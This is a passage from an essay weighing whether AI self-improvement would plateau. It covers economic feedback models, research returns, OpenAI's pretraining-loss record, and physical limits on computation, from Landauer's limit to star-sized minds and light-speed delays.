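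Other delays have nothing to do with what the machines can do. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Smith also quotes, blames bottlenecks such as governance. New technology has often been slow to bring benefits. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories didn't see most of the benefit until the 1920s, after their owners had replaced one big steam engine with many small electric motors and rearranged the buildings around them. The poor results in 1900 did not mean that electricity had reached its limit.

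Mukunda makes the strongest case that the delay will last. He argues that intelligence is most powerful where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics and coding, and that people use it there first, so the problems that remain are those where it helps less. His example is cancer, because experiments on living bodies take years however clever the experimenter is. He also cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation that Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%.

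This arithmetic is called Amdahl's law. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with two years spent on thinking and eight on experiments, trials and paperwork. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would cut the total to eight years, making the project 25% faster. A machine a million times cleverer would save no more time if the other eight years stayed the same.

But they might not stay the same, because a better thinker would waste fewer of them on drugs that were never going to work. A preliminary version of GPT-6.2 recently helped design small proteins meant to stick to five targets connected with cancer and immune disorders. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 stuck, with at least one success for each target, according to El País. The laboratory still had to make and test them, and nobody yet knows whether any would help a patient. The physicists' small share of the Manhattan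 Project's budget is misleading for a similar reason. Without them the plants would have had nothing worth making, and cleverer engineers might have found a cheaper way to make it.

When a cleverer machine comes along and not much changes, the cause could be a limit on intelligence or a bottleneck elsewhere. Tasks that depend only on thinking can show which it is. If intelligence had run into a limit near the human level, better models should have stopped doing better even at those tasks. But in mathematics, where a model needs no laboratory, permit or factory, they went from 5% of Tier 4 to the Riemann hypothesis in about 16 months. The slow response of the economy is therefore poor evidence that minds can't get much better than ours.

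It is better evidence for a more modest version of Sosin's claim. A machine could keep getting smarter for a long time while the world changed only as fast as people could run trials and build things. Its owners might then question whether further improvements were worth the cost of the electricity.

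## Whether each gain in intelligence pays for the next

Once machines do much of the research that produces better machines, each improvement makes the next round of researchers more capable. It also leaves one fewer improvement to find. If the first effect is stronger, intelligence could keep growing until something outside the research stops it. If the second is stronger, intelligence could level off by itself, perhaps not far above where it started.

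### Two ways for gains to shrink

Chalmers's proportionality thesis is a bet on the first effect. If it is true, a machine that is 10% more intelligent is at least 10% better at designing minds. Chalmers thinks this may even be too modest, because small differences in design ability can have large results. In his example, Alan Turing's abilities were not hugely greater than an average person's, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. (Turing also had good timing. Someone with the same brain in 1700 would have had no electronics to work with.)

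In Chalmers's example of how the thesis could fail, each percentage gain is half the one before. If the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence, its successors score 110, 115.5, 118.4, 119.9 and so on. Each generation scores higher than the last, but none exceeds about 121.4.

Now suppose the gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, where each is 10% divided by the number of the generation. The first two gains are the same as before, but the fourth takes the score to 122.3, which is already above Chalmers's ceiling, and later machines eventually pass any level. Generations 101 to 200 each gain at least 0.05%, so the hundred of them together gain at least 5%. Generations 201 to 400 each gain at least 0.025%, and there are two hundred of them, so together they also gain at least 5%. Each time the number of generations doubles again, the score rises by at least another 5%.

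Diminishing returns therefore need not impose a ceiling, but they can still cause a very long plateau. In the second series, the score first doubles after about 620 generations and doubles again after about 640,000. With a new generation every month, the first doubling takes about 52 years and the second more than 50,000.

### The growth equation

Economists often describe this kind of feedback with one equation:

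rate of improvement = *k* × *A*^*r*

Here *A* measures the machines' ability, and *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* determines how the pace changes as ability rises.

| *r* | What doubling *A* does to the pace | How long each doubling takes compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Halves it | Four times as long |
| 0 | Nothing | Twice as long |
| ½ | Raises it by 41% | 1.41 times as long |
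| 1 | Doubles it | The same time |
| 2 | Quadruples it | Half as long |

When *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, like money earning a fixed rate of interest. When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would really happen. The infinite result is a sign that the equation will stop fitting the facts before the four years are up, but it doesn't show what level machines will have reached by that point.

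When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Many discussions treat this as the case where growth fizzles out, but under the equation growth never stops, even when *r* is negative. The pace is above zero at every level, so ability eventually passes any given level and has no ceiling. In Ord's most extreme example of growth as a power of time, *r* is −999. Ability doubles only when the time since the start has grown by a factor of 2 to the power 1,000, a number with 302 digits. In practice, nobody could distinguish this from a complete stop.

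For growth to end at a definite level, something has to cancel it out there. The best-known way to write this subtracts a second term:

rate of improvement = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*

The second term slows growth as ability rises. If *K* is 1,000, the term removes 1% of the growth when ability is 10, half when it is 500, and all of it when it is 1,000. The result is a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first, then flattens out at *K*. Biologists use the same curve for populations with limited food, such as rabbits on an island. Any of the ceilings on Ord's list could slow growth in this way.

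Ord adds that the simpler equation rules out a halt only because of its form. Economists chose a power of *A* because it is convenient, and other equations that fit the same data equally well have a ceiling. The usual models therefore can't establish that growth would never stop, because the modellers assumed this when they picked the equation.

The rabbit example also shows why present measurements can't settle the matter. If *A* is 10 today and *K* is 1,000, growth is 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling. If *K* is a million, growth is 0.001% slower. No test of intelligence is nearly precise enough to detect the difference, so we can't distinguish a ceiling a hundred times above us from one a hundred thousand times above us. Ord himself makes the more general point that unless we know the form of the equation, no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion,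 because weak growth in one range can be followed by stronger growth in another. He would still count high returns today as some evidence for an explosion, and low returns as some evidence against it.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Sceptics think the evidence points to low returns. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb gathered much of it in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). For decades, the number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years, but keeping this up in the 2010s took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The economists found that research had also become less productive in farming and medicine.

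The same thing should happen in AI research, because each idea can be found only once. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that researchers have already made and can't repeat: removing duplicate passages from training text, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion would require growth to keep accelerating for a long time, and that believers in one have not produced the strong evidence such an unusual claim requires. He draws on the work of Bloom and his colleagues on the shortage of ideas, and also points to bottlenecks that extra intelligence can't remove and to physical limits on computers. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often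 brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess and weather forecasting.

The chip figures can also support the other side. Between the early 1970s and the 2010s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with roughly five doublings of transistors. People did all of this research, but if the researchers had been programs running on the chips, the improvement would have supplied the extra researchers many times over. Thorstad's last point is the natural reply. Twice as many transistors need not make a machine twice as good at research. A chip company also needs factories, and better ideas don't make those faster to build.

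Edward Felten, a computer scientist, makes a similar argument from chess on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Computers and chess programs improved enormously over the decades, but the ratings of the best programs rose only roughly linearly. Felten thinks the same may well be true of designing machines. If the pace of improvement depends on the logarithm of intelligence, a mind at level 1,000 might improve by three units a year and a mind at level 1,000,000 by only six. Growth would then be barely faster than linear, so Good was not justified in saying that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

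One problem with this argument is that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a straight line in ratings is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Nobody knows which scale is right for measuring skill at designing minds. A straight line also has no ceiling, so even if Felten is right and there is no explosion, machines could still become far more intelligent than people if they kept improving for long enough.

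In Noahpinion's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam estimated in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He reads OpenAI's internal data as showing that its agents can manage research tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. The estimate from a standard benchmark is four hours.

A loop with a fifth of the necessary strength can be pictured as one in which each gain leads to another a fifth as large. If people pay for a 10% improvement, the improved machines add another 2%, which leads to 0.4%, and so on, for a total of about 12.5%. The loop adds a quarter to the improvement people paid for and then dies away. Progress continues as long as somebody pays for it, and ends when the money, chips or electricity run out. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essays on his blog, wonders how much the loop's weakness matters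 while the models are improving so steadily anyway.

More machines might strengthen the loop, since ten billion copies of a program can try many ideas. Naam doubts this in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* In the experiments he reviews, adding agents speeds up work but does much less to solve harder problems, and the gains shrink so quickly that they may stop. This is the strongest challenge so far to the idea that a crowd of human-level machines would automatically amount to a superintelligence. Naam admits that there are few experiments, and OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which many people credit to a large swarm of agents, is a difficult case for his view.

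Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have also fitted an economic model to AI progress. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

### Researchers who improve too

Yudkowsky sees a flaw in all of these measurements, which is that the researchers had the same kind of brain throughout. Those working in 2014 had better tools and more colleagues than those in 1971, but nobody had used the results of the research to improve the researchers' brains. If a saver spends the interest every year, past income is a poor guide to what the saver will earn after starting to reinvest it. Yudkowsky argues that a machine that improves its own thinking is reinvesting in this way, so the human record understates what it could do.

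Some ideas may also be hard to find only for a particular kind of mind, and a better mind may find them easily. Mathematicians worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for decades, and their rate of progress suggested that the remaining ideas were almost out of reach, but OpenAI's models then solved it. The OpenAI essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts that something similar could happen in AI research, where people have often overlooked simple insights for years.

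Reinvestment doesn't guarantee endless growth, because a saver who reinvests everything can still earn less and less if the interest rate keeps falling. In his older essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky expects a self-improving loop either to peter out quickly or to explode, since steady growth in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He also thinks the improvements may be unevenly spread, so that a machine could go through a long stretch where they are easy to find and then reach one where they are rare, or the other way round. In that case, we could infer little from a plateau about what lay beyond it.

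Whether each gain is enough to produce the next therefore depends on the size of the return when machines do the research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson measure this return as the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. If that number is above one, each round of improvement supplies more machine labour than the next round requires, which is the same as *r* being above 1 in the growth equation. Eth and Davidson conclude from past progress in software that the loop could overcome diminishing returns.

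Their approach treats all research labour as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that, if so, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates two quantities that other models combine. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that machines can do, and *efficiency* is how much research they do per unit of computing power on those tasks.

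Efficiency and capability can't make up for each other. If efficiency rises without limit but people still have to do some of the tasks, those tasks limit research output. With the values Tadepalli uses, machines that could do 90% of the tasks would raise output to at most about 370 times what people achieve alone, however much computing they had. At 99%, the limit would be about 130,000 times. Greater capability raises the limit, but if efficiency stays the same, the same computers have to cover more tasks, with less computing for each.

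Tadepalli then estimates both returns from recent data.

| | Best estimate of the return | Range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both have to be above one for the loop to sustain itself with a fixed number of chips and people. When he draws values at random from the likely ranges, this happens 49% of the time. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. Researchers also know least about it, since published estimates of its growth differ by a factor of ten. The loop never sustains itself in the fifth of draws where efficiency grows slowest, but does so 85% of the time in the fifth where it grows fastest.

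This evidence supports only about even odds that returns exceed one, and only for the start of the process. Tadepalli assumes that returns stay constant at every level of technology, which is convenient but cannot be true if there is a ceiling. His model also leaves out the computing power needed to train new systems and run experiments, either of which could become the bottleneck. In the model, returns below one would slow growth but not stop it, because the machines would keep working.

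His capability estimate comes from METR's time horizon, so Ord's warning about that measure applies here. Even a machine with unlimited computing power might be no better than a person at tasks where no program can mark the answers. If judging which research questions are worth asking is one of those tasks, people could remain the bottleneck long after everything else had been automated.

AI could also help with hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a loop in which AI improves software from one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. An efficiency return slightly below one would matter less if the number of chips were growing at the same time. Growth would then depend on factories, raw materials and power stations, and physical limits would do more to end it than a shortage of ideas.

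### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well its models since GPT-3.5 had predicted text. The measure is pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity. A language model gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The more probability it gives to the one that does come next, the lower its loss. OpenAI measures this loss on a part of its own computer code that it keeps out of training.

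GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A more recent model, the one that began to settle open problems in mathematics, had a loss of about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, the typical probability that the models assigned to the right answer rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. The drop from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, but would take about one at the new rate. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as computing power and data increase, would suggest a slowdown.

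Those who expect the loop to sustain itself see this record as evidence for their view. Boaz Barak of OpenAI describes the mechanism in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz relays in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Clever ideas lower the loss, lower loss means a better model, and better models are better at having clever ideas. If returns to AI research were falling steeply, the curve should have been flattening by now.

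But OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a smaller extent to automation, though it adds that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation that fits the dates. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and a model from around March 2026 then combined all the delayed progress. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described that model as two years of research arriving at once. Progress would then have sped up because OpenAI worked through a backlog of ordinary human ideas in a few months, and it would slow again once the backlog was gone. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, only that other explanations have to fit better than this one.

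Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes it is possible. OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces after GPT-4, which might affect the comparison, and the sample of test data is small.

A more serious problem is that loss misses a large part of what makes a model capable. Training on results, which comes after pretraining, can transform a model's abilities while its loss stays the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined index of capability. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored only 137. The figures come from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to OpenAI by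 Anthropic's chief scientist.

The loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but models learned to reason through long problems during that time. One way of improving them had paused while another took over, so someone who looked only at the loss curve would have wrongly concluded that progress had reached a plateau.

The bend of 2026 may be less important than it looks. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability show no matching break. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain when allowed to write longer answers.

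METR has better evidence from inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's investigators concluded Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. They saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent this from continuing. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. For now, the companies doing AI research have the best data on its returns.

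### The floor under the curve

Loss can't fall to zero, because some choices in a programmer's code, such as what to call a variable, are close to arbitrary, and nobody could predict them all. OpenAI says it doesn't know how large this irreducible error is.

How to interpret the whole record depends on where that unknown floor is. If the floor is at 0.3, the step from GPT-4 to a loss of 0.76 removed about a quarter of the removable error. If it is at 0.6, the step removed almost half. If it is at 0.7, the step removed more than 70%, and OpenAI's next target, a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, would be at or below the lowest loss any mind could reach.

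A low ceiling on prediction would not necessarily mean a low ceiling on intelligence. OpenAI expects that as models approach the lowest possible loss, smaller improvements in loss will accompany larger gains in ability. This is plausible, because most of the predictable parts of a program are easy to predict. A model can predict a closing bracket from the line it is on. Predicting the correction to a subtle bug may require understanding the entire program, though the correction might be only one word in ten thousand. The last hundredth of the loss could therefore contain most of the hard thinking. It could also contain obscure habits of OpenAI's programmers, and learning those would not make a model more intelligent.

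Yudkowsky says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the loss curve. If the loss stops falling at about 0.70 a few years from now, OpenAI's human and AI researchers may have run out of ideas. Or the remaining loss may come from parts of the code that nobody could have predicted, in which case they will need a harder test to find out whether their machines are still improving.

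## How far energy, matter and distance would let a mind grow

Even if machine researchers never ran out of ideas, physics would still limit how much energy the minds they designed could use, how much matter could hold their memories and how fast signals could travel between their parts. The limits on energy and matter are so far above what today's computers use that they couldn't cause a plateau near the human level. Distance may be the bigger obstacle for a very large mind, because light takes 17 minutes to cross a machine built around the Sun and 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

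### The energy it takes to forget

When a program sets a memory cell to 0, nothing in the cell shows whether it held a 0 or a 1 before. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961 that erasing a bit in this way must release some heat. The laws that govern atoms never destroy information, so the old value has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random jiggling of atoms. The smallest possible amount of heat is

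*k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *T* is the temperature above absolute zero, *k* is a constant of nature that converts temperature into energy, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, according to Anders Sandberg's *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999). Lifting an apple by a metre takes as much energy as about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of deep space, each erasure takes a hundredth as much energy.

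Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. Adding 3 and 5 and keeping only the 8 erases information, since 2 and 6 would have given the same answer. If the 3 is kept as well, the 5 can be recovered. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation in this reversible way. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, concludes that computing need not release any heat in principle, though every real computer will release some. Correcting an error erases information because it replaces several possible wrong values with one right value. Sandberg adds that a mind can't run the outside world backwards to undo what it has seen. Landauer's limit sets a firm minimum energy for each erasure, but nobody knows how few erasures a thought needs.

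### Limits on speed and storage

A bit's energy limits how fast it can flip. Hans Bremermann used quantum physics to argue that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time, but Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin later proved a similar limit with a sounder argument. Lloyd uses their result to calculate that a kilogram could do at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second if all its mass were usable energy. Dividing the energy among more parts makes each part slower, so the total rate stays the same.

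Lloyd calls a one-litre machine at this limit the ultimate laptop. All its matter would have turned into energy, and its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would release 4 × 10²⁶ watts of heat, about as much as the Sun gives off. Lloyd doesn't promise that anyone will build one. A kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atom could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. But if each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off more than a hundred times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so a computer that works the way ours do would melt long before it got near a quantum speed limit.

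The physicist Jacob Bekenstein discovered that storage also has a limit. The number of bits that fit inside a sphere is at most a constant times its mass times its radius. For a kilogram in a litre, that is about 10⁴² bits. But Lloyd estimates that the ultimate laptop could hold only about 10³¹, and one bit per atom would give about 10²⁵. A laptop today holds around 10¹³. A mind might have trouble finding things in its memory long before it ran out of storage. A machine that read a trillion bits a second, one after another, would need more than 3,000 years to read 10²³ bits.

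Raye stresses in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that extra intelligence doesn't remove limits like these, because they would bind any mind, evolved or built.

### From a brain to a star

A human brain uses about 20 watts (25 by Herculano-Houzel's figures). The largest AI data centre in November 2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,037 million watts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Dividing each amount of power by Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit at room temperature gives the number of bits the brain and the data centre could each erase per second, at most.

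| Source of power | Watts | Most bits it could erase per second |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain | 20 | 7 × 10²¹ |
| The largest AI data centre | 10⁹ | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10³⁷ |
| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| All the stars in the galaxy | about 10³⁷ | about 3 × 10⁵⁷ |

Astronomers know the Sun's output well, and Landauer's limit follows from basic physics, so the figure of 10⁴⁷ for the Sun is reliable for a machine running at room temperature. Epoch AI's estimates of data centre power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The total for the galaxy is a rougher estimate.

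It's much harder to say how much thinking these erasures would allow. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating it. He counts floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. He thinks 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to match a brain, given the right software, and that anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is plausible. One of his methods starts from the top row of the table. If a brain has enough energy for only about 10²² erasures a second, it probably can't be doing vastly more computing than that. He gives less than a 10% chance that matching a brain takes more than 10²¹ operations a second, and he cautions readers not to rely heavily on any of these numbers.

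The largest data centres of 2026 have roughly the computing power of a million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. One H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, does about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations a second. A site like this would therefore match a million brains on Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, though it uses as much energy as 50 million brains. It would match 10,000 brains on his highest plausible estimate and 100 million on his lowest. On the lowest estimate, the data centre does about twice as much computation per watt as a brain, so we can't be sure that the brain is more energy-efficient.

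The uncertainty hardly matters at the scale of a star. The Sun could power 2 × 10²⁵ brains, more than two million billion times the world's population. Computing could also grow a great deal on Earth. The astronomer Greg Laughlin and colleagues calculated that computers used about two ten-millionths as much energy as the Earth gets from sunlight, and that they could become more than ten million times as efficient (Centauri Dreams, *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales*, 2021).

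Exponential growth would use up this room fast, because a factor of 4 × 10¹⁷ is only about 58 doublings. If the power of the largest data centre doubled every year, after 27 years it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and after 58 it would equal the Sun's whole output. No construction industry could keep up that pace.

### How large one machine can get

A machine that produces heat throughout its volume gets hotter as it grows, because its volume increases faster than its surface area. Sandberg's blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* considers a solid ball that produces as much heat per litre as a human brain and cools only by radiation. At a radius of 2 kilometres, it would reach 3,600 kelvin, hot enough to melt ordinary matter. A ball of modern computer chips would reach that temperature at a radius of 29 centimetres.

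Pumping coolant through the ball allows it to be larger, and so does running its parts more slowly. With some kinds of component, running at 3% of full speed cuts the heat from each part to a thousandth, so the ball can be a thousand times as wide. It then has a billion times as many parts, each working about 30 times more slowly, and does about 30 million times as much computing in total. If only total computing matters, a large, slow machine is therefore better than a small, fast one.

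Sandberg's 1999 paper sketches a planet-sized computer called Zeus, a diamond-like ball with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. A solid diamond ball much larger than this would collapse under its own weight. The processors form an outer layer only 1,350 metres thick, and the connections between them fill nearly all the rest. Zeus runs at 4 degrees above absolute zero, where it can radiate only about 10 billion watts, the power of ten large data centres. It could do up to 10⁴⁹ operations a second but erase only about 3 × 10³² bits a second, so fewer than one operation in ten million billion could erase a bit. Almost everything in the design depends on reversible computing working at a scale nobody has come near.

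A planet is too small to use all the power of a star. To radiate away the Sun's output, a machine the size of Jupiter would need a surface at about 18,000 degrees, three times as hot as the Sun's. The mailing-list post *M-Brains trump J-Brains* made this objection to planet-sized computers in 1999 and proposed a "Matrioshka Brain" instead, named after nested Russian dolls. In *Matrioshka Brains*, Bradbury (1999) went on to develop a design in which shells of computers surround a star, and each shell runs on the heat of the one inside it.

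Sandberg's own version, Uranos, is a swarm of separate machines that orbit a Sun-like star at the Earth's distance from the Sun. Given its temperature and the share of sunlight it could use, he estimates that it could perform about 8 × 10⁴⁵ erasures a second, roughly a twentieth of the figure in the table. It would use most of the solid matter in the planets. Genewein and colleagues warn that even a superintelligence might not be able to build something like this.

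A larger shell would be colder, so each erasure would use less energy. Sandberg calculates that the best shell for erasing bits would be 6 degrees above absolute zero and more than 4,000 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Light would need 52 days to cross it. Sandberg rejects this shell as impractical because of both the material it would take and the delay.

### How long the parts must wait

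No signal travels faster than light, so one side of a system cannot affect the other in less than the light-crossing time, which is how long light takes to cross the system. The last column of this table shows how long that wait would seem to a mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person, the speed that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed for machines.

| Size of the mind | Light-crossing time | How long the wait would seem |
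|---|---|---|
| The Earth | 0.04 seconds | 7 minutes |
| A shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun | 17 minutes | 4 months |
| The Sun and the nearest other star | 4.2 years | 42,000 years |
| The galaxy | 100,000 years | A billion years |

A reply takes twice as long, since the question has to travel too.

Sandberg compares the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time one part takes to do one step. The two are about equal in a human brain, where a nerve cell needs about a thousandth of a second to fire and recover, and a fast signal takes about as long to cross the brain. A processor in Zeus would complete about 40 billion steps while waiting for a signal from the far side, and one in Uranos would complete more than 600 trillion.

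The faster a mind thinks, the more it is held back by the time signals take to cross it. A person's mind as a whole takes a few tenths of a second to respond to anything. Sandberg calculates that a machine mind running at that pace could be 30,000 kilometres across, more than twice the width of the Earth, before light-speed delays slowed it down. At 10,000 times that pace it could be only 3 kilometres across, and at a million times only 30 metres.

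### One mind or many

A mind that filled the galaxy would take about 100,000 years to have a single thought that drew on information from every part of it. The galaxy is about 13 billion years old, so there has been time for roughly 130,000 such thoughts. If a person has ten moments of thought a second, they have about that many in under four hours.

Sandberg doesn't think long delays rule out a single mind, because human minds already cope with shorter ones. Someone who touches a hot stove pulls their hand away before they feel any pain. Fast, simple systems in the body and brain handle most tasks, and slower ones step in when necessary. People feel that they consciously started actions that lower levels began several tenths of a second earlier, and they still feel like a single mind. A larger mind might have many more levels, each slower than the one below. The universe could seem to move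 at a comfortable speed to the top level, even though it would seem frozen to the mind's fastest parts.

This seems reasonable for a mind the size of a planet, and perhaps for one around a star. Companies manage to act as one with delays much longer than seventeen minutes. But in a person, the lower levels can't do much before the higher ones catch up. Between two galactic thoughts, the part of the mind around each star would have 100,000 years to itself. If it thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, that would be a billion years of experience, more than evolution took to get from worms to people. By the time an instruction arrived from the other side of the galaxy, the minds that sent and received it might both have changed beyond recognition.

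The parts of a galactic mind could still share a purpose. If a hundred identical copies set off for a hundred stars with the same plan, they could all carry it out on the same day without communicating. But they couldn't quickly combine anything new they learned along the way, so most of the thinking would happen around single stars. It would be more accurate to call this a civilisation of many minds that share some agreements made long ago.

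### Whether growth would stop at a star

Ord says that growth beyond the solar system would be "slow and cubic". If a mind sent machines out in every direction at a steady speed, they would fill a sphere, whose volume grows eightfold each time its radius doubles. (The galaxy is a fairly thin disc, so the growth would later drop to about fourfold.) At a tenth of the speed of light, the machines would travel 100 light years in 1,000 years and reach about 15,000 stars, which is only about 14 doublings from the Sun alone. A mind that had grown exponentially until it used the whole Sun would then almost stop growing.

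To double its energy, a mind around the Sun would have to include another star, which would also increase the delay between its parts from 17 minutes to more than four years, over 100,000 times as long. No earlier doubling would have increased the delay so much. If intelligence depends on how much a mind can bring together at once, a mind around one star might be about as intelligent as any mind could usefully be. This is the strongest argument for a natural stopping level, and that level would be far above the human range.

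How large a single mind can grow depends on how long it can wait for signals to cross it, because they can't travel faster than light. A mind that needed to act as one within a hundredth of a second would have to be smaller than the Earth, while one willing to wait a century could include thousands of stars. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* similarly concludes that making any computer larger always adds capacity, but that a machine whose parts have to stay synchronised has a maximum size.

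A mind could get more power than the Sun gives off without going to another star, because the Sun burns its hydrogen slowly and will leave most of it unused. Sandberg suggests that advanced civilisations might mine stars for hydrogen, run their own fusion reactors and live in the cold between the stars. Reversible computing would let a mind that did this do more computation with the same power.

Those who expect growth to continue can point out that the galaxy has about 10¹⁰ times as much power as the Sun, and that a mind might want it for reasons other than deeper thought. Even if its parts did not think as one, it could run more minds, keep more memories, survive the death of any one star and control events over a wider area. Selection among minds would also favour those that spread.

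The two sides are partly measuring different things. Total computing power could keep growing as long as there were more stars to reach. The intelligence of the most capable single mind could level off at the scale of one star or smaller, while the number of such minds kept rising. That seems the most likely outcome if minds ever get so far, but it rests on a guess that the most valuable thinking can't be spread across stars when messages between them take years.

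### Problems worth a galaxy

Whether the guess is right depends on the problems a mind wants to solve. Lloyd notes that a large computer with its energy spread out suits work that can be divided among many parts, while a compact one suits work that must be done one step at a time.

Trying every possible key to a code is an ideal job for a large machine, because each star's computers can test their own share of the keys, and only those that find the right one need to report back. But even here, a bigger machine isn't always better. A search that would take the computers around one star a million years would take about 67 years if it were divided among the 15,000 stars within 100 light years, assuming they already had computers. Sending out the instructions and getting the answer back could each add up to 100 years, for a total of less than 270. If every star in the galaxy took part, the computing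 would be over almost at once, but nobody could be sure of the result until signals had come back from the most distant stars, up to 100,000 years later.

Using the whole galaxy would be the fastest choice only for a search that would take one star about 10¹⁶ years, a million times as long as a star like the Sun shines. Some searches are that large, and listing every possible game of chess would be far larger. It's harder to think of a practical question whose answer would be worth the wait, although there might be one in mathematics.

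Other problems would benefit from equipment spread across great distances rather than from more computing power. Telescopes on opposite sides of the galaxy could watch the same distant object from angles that no single observatory will have. An archive spread over a million stars could survive almost any disaster. Such projects would lose nothing if their parts exchanged messages only once in 100,000 years.

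A mind that expands to a second star can't use it to speed up work in which each step depends on the last. A long chain of reasoning is like this if no step can be guessed before the previous one is finished. So is an argument between two people, or an experiment whose result decides what to try next. A distant star also can't help a mind meet a short deadline. If an asteroid will hit in a month, advice from a star four light years away will come too late.

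Even when work divides perfectly, the gain from adding more computers can be small. In the travelling salesman problem, if each extra town doubles the work, computers powered by 200 billion stars could handle only about 37 more towns than those powered by one star in the same time, even ignoring communication delays between the stars.

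## What the absence of visible galactic civilisations shows

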